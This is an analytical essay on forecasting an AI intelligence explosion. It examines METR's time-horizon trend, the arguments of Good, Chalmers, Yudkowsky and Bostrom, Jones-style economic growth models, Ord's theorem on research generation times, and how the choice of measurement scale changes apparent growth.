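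### Exponential growth without an explosion

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in January 2018 that even if the trend continues, it wouldn't amount to a singularity. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of several posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that exponential growth is common and can be slow. In the next post, he gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. It grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion".

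The savings account example shows that exponential growth alone doesn't imply an explosion. It doesn't refute Kurzweil, whose claim is about a much higher growth rate, so Felten added a second comparison. By his figures, computing power had grown by 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement, but the effect on people's lives had been gradual. People value computing for what it helps them do, and using more of it to improve health, for example, brings sharply diminishing returns.

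This objection is more serious because it applies to a trend that was fast. It is strongest for computing power alone. Throughout the period Felten describes, people had to decide what to do with the faster machines, so human attention limited the benefits. A rapid rise in the range of work machines can do without people would loosen that limit. Forecasting a singularity from a trend therefore requires measuring what AI systems can do, as well as how much computing they run on.

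Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. World population once grew by 0.001% a year, and later by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano granted that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the important question was whether the economy had room to reach growth of 10% or even 100% a year. His examples show that Felten's generalization was too broad. But by Christiano's own account, economic output has grown only exponentially since about 1950. Computing's growth rate also rose over the long run but hasn't risen recently.

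### METR's time horizon

The most influential trend in current forecasts is the growth of AI's abilities, measured directly. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the "time horizon", which measures the tasks a model can do by how long they take a skilled person. Forecasters can extend the resulting curve without adopting a theory of why it rises.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six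 times.

Next, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β). It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was originally a little over two hours, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

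In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and revised its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of under four minutes for the early versions of GPT-4 and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The table's last column shows how long each rate would take to raise the horizon from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

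| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years |

All three figures describe the same history, yet the forecasts differ by two years. METR reports that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also rejects a logistic curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. But a pure exponential has a constant doubling time, so the shorter recent doubling times could mean that growth is super-exponential, or that it switched once to a faster rate around 2024. Only 14 models were re-estimated on the new tasks, which is too few to clearly distinguish these two explanations.

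The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. With the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The slope holds up better against errors in the human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long tasks take. No variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased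 if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because it would then have understated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional.

Equal steps on the chart also need not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used records of which AI systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks much longer than today's will follow the same pattern, so progress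 on those tasks could become faster or slower even if the doubling time stayed steady.

METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test new models. The January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extending the line to months or years is also difficult because all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires them to collaborate (METR, 2026).

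METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. That task is close to real AI research, so a rising time horizon on automatically scored tasks may overstate how soon AI could run such research by itself.

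### Trusting the trend once AI does the research

METR's curve has no mechanism built into it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the models' horizons without using their release dates, so the exponential pattern is purely an observation. This is in one way a strength, because a theory of AI progress depends on numbers that nobody has measured well, whereas the trend has held through several changes in how companies build their models. A forecaster can reasonably expect whatever combination of better software and more computing produced the trend to produce a few more doublings.

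That reasoning assumes that the causes stay much the same. For most of the period since 2019, people did nearly all the research. If AI systems take it over, research effort could grow far faster and the doubling time could shrink. But the remaining discoveries might also be harder, in which case the extra effort might only keep the old trend going. Six years of data from a time when people did the work can't show which effect will be larger. In Moravec's mixed model, for example, growth looks like an ordinary exponential until a few years before it becomes infinite.

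The change may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence from the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the public version. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the main finding as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

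The forecast depends on what the forecaster assumes caused this doubling of speed, which the trend alone doesn't show. If the doubling happened once, the line becomes steeper but stays straight. If faster progress produces better AI researchers, which produce still faster progress, the line curves upward. The METR researcher Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this feedback loop implies superintelligence within a year.

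The economist Tadepalli (2026) supplies such an assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using METR's trend as one of his inputs. In his model, AI progress accelerates without additional chips or researchers only if the share of research tasks AI can do rises fast enough and the computing it needs to do them falls fast enough. The time horizon gives an estimate of the first but not the second, because it leaves out how much computing a completed task takes. Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, and an explosion followed in 49% of the runs. The uncertainty came mostly from software efficiency, which METR's curve doesn't measure.

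## The case for research feedback

Forecasters who expect a feedback loop care most about who does the research, which a trend line leaves out. While people do the research, effort can grow only as fast as companies can hire and train them. Once AI systems can do it, each improvement in AI adds to the effort that goes into the next one. The pace of progress then depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next.

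A forecast of this kind can hold even if Moore's law ends. In their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon say they do not assume that Moore's law will continue. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck in AI, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it by 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

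### Good's argument and the size of each step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because such a machine would also be better at designing machines, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

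Chalmers argues that if people design a machine more intelligent than any person, it will also be better than people at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

Good's argument shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good's conclusion needs a further premise to rule out such shrinking gains.

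Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue in the debate.

Even if the thesis is true, the speed of the explosion depends on how long each generation takes. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes 73 generations, which is 146 years if each takes two years and about six years if each takes a month. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and so finish the next design sooner. Either could happen without the other. If a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice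 as fast and 10% more intelligent, the calendar time per generation keeps halving, as in Solomonoff's series, and both speed and intelligence become infinite after four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out. Barring disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of interest, he expects the step from human-level AI to AI beyond any human, and the further step to superintelligence, to take no more than decades each.

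His evidence for the thesis is thin. He argues that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point and can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. And it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. One could add that Turing's machines didn't design any successors, so the example doesn't cover even one full round of the loop.

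Thorstad's objections leave the thesis unsupported but don't show that it is false. His argument that it is false relies on falling research productivity. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline as human ones, because the remaining ideas are hard for anyone to find. This is probably right, but the feedback loop only needs research effort to grow fast enough to offset the decline, and AI researchers would increase that effort. Whether the increase would outweigh the decline is a quantitative question, which much of the later work tries to state precisely.

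### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the return on cognitive reinvestment as the crucial quantity. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better. The return is how much thinking ability it gains for the thinking it puts in.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons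 alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster, because each generation would have been shorter. The example shows that a forecast needs both the return per round, which is k here, and the time per round, though Yudkowsky doesn't argue that AI must behave like uranium.

He calls the case where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems take exponentially more computing for each additional step in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work in itself may gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those units raises the next gain by less than 0.01.

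If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. That is gradual only by comparison, since an economy doubling every month would grow a thousandfold in ten months.

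Yudkowsky favors the third possibility, an intelligence explosion with k well above 1. He argues that people have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in larger or faster brains. An AI could reinvest directly in its own thinking by rewriting its software or renting more machines, without waiting for new chip factories. He cites human evolution as evidence against the idea that increasing intelligence takes exponentially growing effort, since it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and improvements that came easily through evolution may still be hard to engineer.

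Chess gives more direct evidence that software can improve without faster hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a chess rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second. His figure for Deep Blue seems to leave out its special-purpose chess chips, which Moravec thought equivalent to 3 trillion instructions per second, so the gain from software may have been much larger. The example shows that there was room for better software, but not that a feedback loop could exploit it, because people wrote the better program and a program that plays chess well doesn't help anyone design the next one.

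When Yudkowsky met Kurzweil, he asked why Kurzweil's chart extended Moore's law unchanged past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match, and expected faster engineers to speed up the trend.

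Computers have helped engineers design chips for decades, yet doubling times haven't kept shrinking. Yudkowsky answers that better tools are not the same as faster researchers. His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. He thought it would be very wrong to expect them to fall back to roughly the pace of 1998, because most of the thinking happened in the engineers' heads. If so, the record of computer-aided design is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop. It also offers little support for one, since nobody has yet seen a technology in which the researchers themselves speed up.

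### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom stated the problem as a rule in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. The effort can come from people and, increasingly, from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of this quality-weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit, so it is the inverse of research productivity.

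The figures in Bostrom's example, a first doubling in 7.5 months and infinity at 18, fit a simple equation. Let people contribute a constant effort c, let the system contribute effort equal to its own intelligence I, and let recalcitrance be 1/I:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

People working alone would double I every 18 months. At the start I equals c, so the system does half the work. The first doubling then takes 18 × log₂(4/3), or about 7.5 months, and I becomes infinite at exactly 18 months. Moravec's mixed model of human and machine research leads to the same equation.

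The infinity depends on assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one more unit. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) works out the results of other assumptions. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth eventually becomes linear. The table applies all three assumptions to Bostrom's starting point, with the same rate of improvement on the first day. The growth exponent p is the value the equation approaches when the system does nearly all the work of improving itself.

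| Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | p | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2 | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays the same | 1 | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Doubles | 0 | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes at most twice as long on one curve as on another, but a thousandfold rise takes anywhere from a year and a half to two thousand years. An observer would find it hard to tell from the first doubling which curve growth was following, especially if measurements of intelligence were noisy.

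So the argument depends on recalcitrance, and Bostrom offers several reasons to expect it to be low. If the first human-level AI were a computer simulation of a brain, programmers could quickly simplify it to make it run faster. An AI that had learned from a small collection of texts could go on to read a whole national library. Thorstad finds such scenarios plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them. They describe quick gains after a new invention but give no reason to expect the gains to continue for many rounds. The library example is also outdated, because developers have since trained their models on much of the text available online, so we can't assume that a future AI would get the same gain again.

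Benthall argues for high recalcitrance by looking at prediction, which almost any intelligent task requires. In his account, an ideal predictor starts with some expectations and updates them correctly as data arrive. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can improve its initial expectations only by learning from data, and new data have to come from the outside world. An AI that changed only its own code would therefore run out of improvements.

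The existence of these limits doesn't show they are close. Practical systems are far from perfect calculation, so they could improve a great deal before reaching it. Human researchers also improve AI systems by trying new designs and keeping the ones that learn better, and Benthall's argument gives no reason why an AI couldn't do the same. The most useful part of the argument is its point about data, that thinking faster won't help an AI much if it has to run slow experiments to learn anything new.

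Benthall also points out a more basic weakness in Bostrom's rule, which has no unit for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Without units, nobody can check whether recalcitrance doubles or halves.

### The economists' model

Economists avoid part of this problem by modeling something they can measure more easily, the efficiency of software. Ord shows how they adapt an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

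dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, or how much research work the software does with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labor, and δ sets the overall productivity of a researcher. The exponents λ and β describe what slows research.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the percentage they add each year falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

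With a fixed number of human researchers and a β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to growth in the number of researchers. If that number rises by a constant percentage n each year, A eventually grows at a constant annual rate of n × λ/β. The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio r, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

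Now let AI do the research. Its total labor is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips, C, is constant, the equation belongs to the family dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β, or equivalently r to be above 1. The loop is weaker when researchers duplicate effort, which lowers λ, and when ideas quickly get harder to find, but it can still accelerate with both effects present.

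Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. When A doubles, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so it takes 2^(0.5/0.6), or about 1.78, times as much labor to keep A growing at the same percentage rate. But doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the AI labor, which is more than the required increase, so growth speeds up. Here r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling of A raises the labor needed by a factor of 2.24. The AI labor still only doubles, so percentage growth slows. Now r is 0.86 and p is 0.9, and A grows roughly as the tenth power of time.

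The table shows how long these cases take, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain, and twenty are roughly a millionfold.

| β (with λ = 0.6) | r | p | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | after 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | never |
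| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 7 years | 20.9 years | never |

The middle row shows the coincidence that Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky depended on, in which difficulty and ability rise at exactly the same rate. Economists call this a knife edge because a slight change in the exponents makes growth faster or slower than exponential. Yet over the first ten doublings, the two outer rows differ by less than a factor of two. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 determines whether the equation ever reaches infinity, but for a thousandfold gain, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much.

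Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply this reasoning in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves AI software on a fixed stock of chips. They ask whether software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been growing, which in Jones's model means an r above 1. They find that it probably has, and conclude that the first systems able to do all AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months. They list the fixed stock of chips as one of the main obstacles. Labor in the equation means thinking, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same chips.

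Decades of steady progress in chips or software don't by themselves show that feedback would accelerate, because that progress also depends on how fast the research effort grew. In Jones's model, an exponentially growing workforce produces exponential progress for any positive r, even one far below 1. Yudkowsky argued that if the difficulty of improving chips rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers couldn't have achieved exponential progress in the past. This would be true if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into each generation of chips.

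### An explosion of efficiency

Good imagined smarter designers, whereas A in the economists' model measures how efficiently chips run AI labor of a given quality. If A rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many human-level AI researchers, or run them faster, but the researchers need not be more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a labor explosion.

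An advantage of the model is that it doesn't depend on Chalmers's proportionality thesis or any scale of intelligence. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful than making it cheaper.

But the model isn't enough to forecast far superhuman AI, because it doesn't determine whether a huge number of competent researchers would find out how to build something much more intelligent. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a program can check the answers. In fields without such checks, current methods might stall even with unlimited computing power. The feedback loop could then make AI labor almost free while some abilities barely improved.

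### When research comes in rounds

A differential equation like Jones's treats feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, research happens in rounds. An AI system helps develop its successor, which the company must train before it can start working. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

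If every round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². The continuous equation with p = 2 would reach infinity after one unit of time, but in rounds A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes a month, A grows more than three-million-fold in five months.

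The doubling time in this example shrinks toward zero, from a month at the start to less than three days in the fifth round, while the generation time stays at one month. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows only that growth is super-exponential.

For the general case, Ord lets the length of the rounds vary. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for their durations. He proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

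- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains from the rounds add up to more than any finite limit.

The rounds must get shorter fast enough for their sum to be finite. Rounds that keep halving, as in Solomonoff's series, meet this condition. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Shortening them only slightly faster, with lengths of 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n, makes the total finite, at about 101.

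Neither condition can make up for a shortfall in the other. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in every round but has no singularity, because its nth round takes time 1/n. Another loop adds only 1/n in its nth round, yet it reaches infinity at a finite date because its rounds shorten as 1/n^1.01.

In Chalmers's combined explosion, the halving of design time makes the singularity possible. The result would still be infinite even if the 10% gains in intelligence shrank considerably.

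Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, as when an AI rewrites its scaffold, the program that organizes its work. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades. The short loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains if the rest stayed the same. An AI could shorten the longer loops, but each seems likely to have a minimum length.

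If the rounds of research have a minimum length, and each improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches a ceiling, which could come from the hardware, the kind of algorithm, the training data or the limits of intelligence itself.

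The effect of a minimum length for each round depends on what that minimum is. Suppose each round makes AI 20% better, the first takes 26 weeks, and every later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into 260 weeks, so the singularity would arrive in five years. If a round can't take less than one week, growth becomes exponential after about 250 weeks, when AI is about 285 times as capable as at the start. This prevents the singularity, but AI still becomes a thousand times as capable by about week 257, before the singularity was due. If a round can't take less than 13 weeks, the same gain takes more than ten years, compared with 19 years if every round took 26 weeks.

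Ord's theorem therefore removes the infinity from the forecast, but he warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. The theorem also makes the argument harder to settle with data. If growth followed the simple equation dA/dt = kA^p, measuring p once would show whether it will explode. Without that assumption, a singularity depends on the whole course of growth, and measurements from a limited stretch can't confirm it or rule it out. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, that one early point can't establish a lasting pattern, thus applies to evidence on both sides. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for acceleration and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but r could change as AI improves.

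Generation time is easier to observe than how r will change. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

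## Whether capability grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale

Any claim about how fast AI improves needs a measure of capability. Thorstad thinks the available measures are evidence against an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear growth in performance. If he is right, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing grew faster than exponentially.

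He also points out that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold from 1972 to 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who accepts the figure to explain what kind of intelligence grew that much, and why more of it should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design machines.

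### Performance and computing in five fields

Thorstad takes his evidence on performance from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), in which Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of how well computer systems in games, science and industry performed and how much computing power they used. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in performance.

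| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | error of three-day temperature forecasts | ⅓ °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the real structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil (BP) | success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

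The evidence is uneven. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues wanted to compare four companies but had usable data only for BP. The percentages also probably overstate computing's contribution, because software improved over the same years. The paper cites a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

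Thompson and colleagues also tried a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a constant factor. It explains 80% of the variation in chess performance and 63% in Go. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, but they give little reason to prefer the logarithmic curve that Thorstad's argument needs.

Exponential growth in computing can produce exponential growth in intelligence even if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing. If intelligence rose with the square root of computing, for example, it would still grow exponentially, with a doubling time twice as long. Thorstad mistakenly argues that any less-than-proportional relationship would require computing to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. Only a much weaker relationship, such as a logarithmic one, would turn exponential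 growth in computing into linear growth in intelligence.

### The chess chart

Ed Felten made a similar argument from chess in his second post for Princeton CITP. His chart shows the Elo ratings of chess programs rising in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms both improved exponentially. He found it very plausible that designing machines has the same diminishing returns. If a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence eventually grows like t log t, where t is time, which is barely faster than linear.

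Whether the chess record is linear depends on how Elo ratings work. A player rated D points above an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. Ord points out that the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, playing strength. Strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds between them.

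Suppose a program gains 50 points a year, which is about the historical rate, and keeps playing against its original version:

| Years | Rating gain | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating grows linearly, the odds double every 2.4 years, and the expected score levels off. Any exponential becomes linear on a log scale, because if A = A₀e^(kt), then log A = log A₀ + kt.

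The results of Thompson and colleagues also depend on the scale. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four. Measured by those odds, playing strength rises roughly as the 0.6 power of computing. This is less than proportional, but strength still grows exponentially when computing does.

Readers raised this objection at the time, and Felten answered it in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, so the question is which measure is more natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. But equal steps on a scale that is convenient for ranking people need not be equal steps in the ability to design machines.

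In Felten's own model of self-improvement, how fast intelligence appears to grow depends on the scale used to measure it. If intelligence I follows his rule, dI/dt = k log I, its growth looks almost linear. The rescaled measure J = e^I then follows dJ/dt = kJ log(log J), which is eventually faster than exponential. Neither measure reaches infinity in finite time.

His other point, that chess has a ceiling, holds on either scale. He cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. These figures come from different groups of players and are only roughly comparable, but they imply that a perfect player would be about 62 times as strong as Carlsen, so no machine could be even a hundred times as strong. The best programs already outclass every human player, but machines could dominate chess completely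 without meeting a definition of the singularity that requires them to be "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people.

### Two measures of current AI

The same ambiguity affects the two best-known measures of general progress in AI. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to combine results from more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains its central equation:

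score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between C and D into a score between 0 and 1. Elo uses almost the same formula, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one, so a percentage rise in the index is not meaningful.

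The index has grown linearly. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest score, 166.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has instead grown exponentially, recently doubling about every three to four months. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. Solving another 6% of METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the score produces an exponential rise in the horizon.

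The published figures support him. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew from under four minutes to about five hours, which is more than six doublings. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the index rose by 5 points and the horizon grew from about five hours to twelve. Both comparisons give roughly four index points per doubling. If the index rose by 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every three and a half months, which agrees with METR's estimates.

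Lewis uses the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 to show why time horizons shouldn't be read as amounts of capability. The horizon grew by about seven hours, more than the entire previous horizon, so on that reading a minor update was a larger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. He suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the time horizon would be closer to ability. This is plausible, since people's completion times do tend to vary by multiples, but equal steps on the index don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability either. They depend on the assumed shape of σ, and a different function, a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, fits the benchmark data almost equally well.

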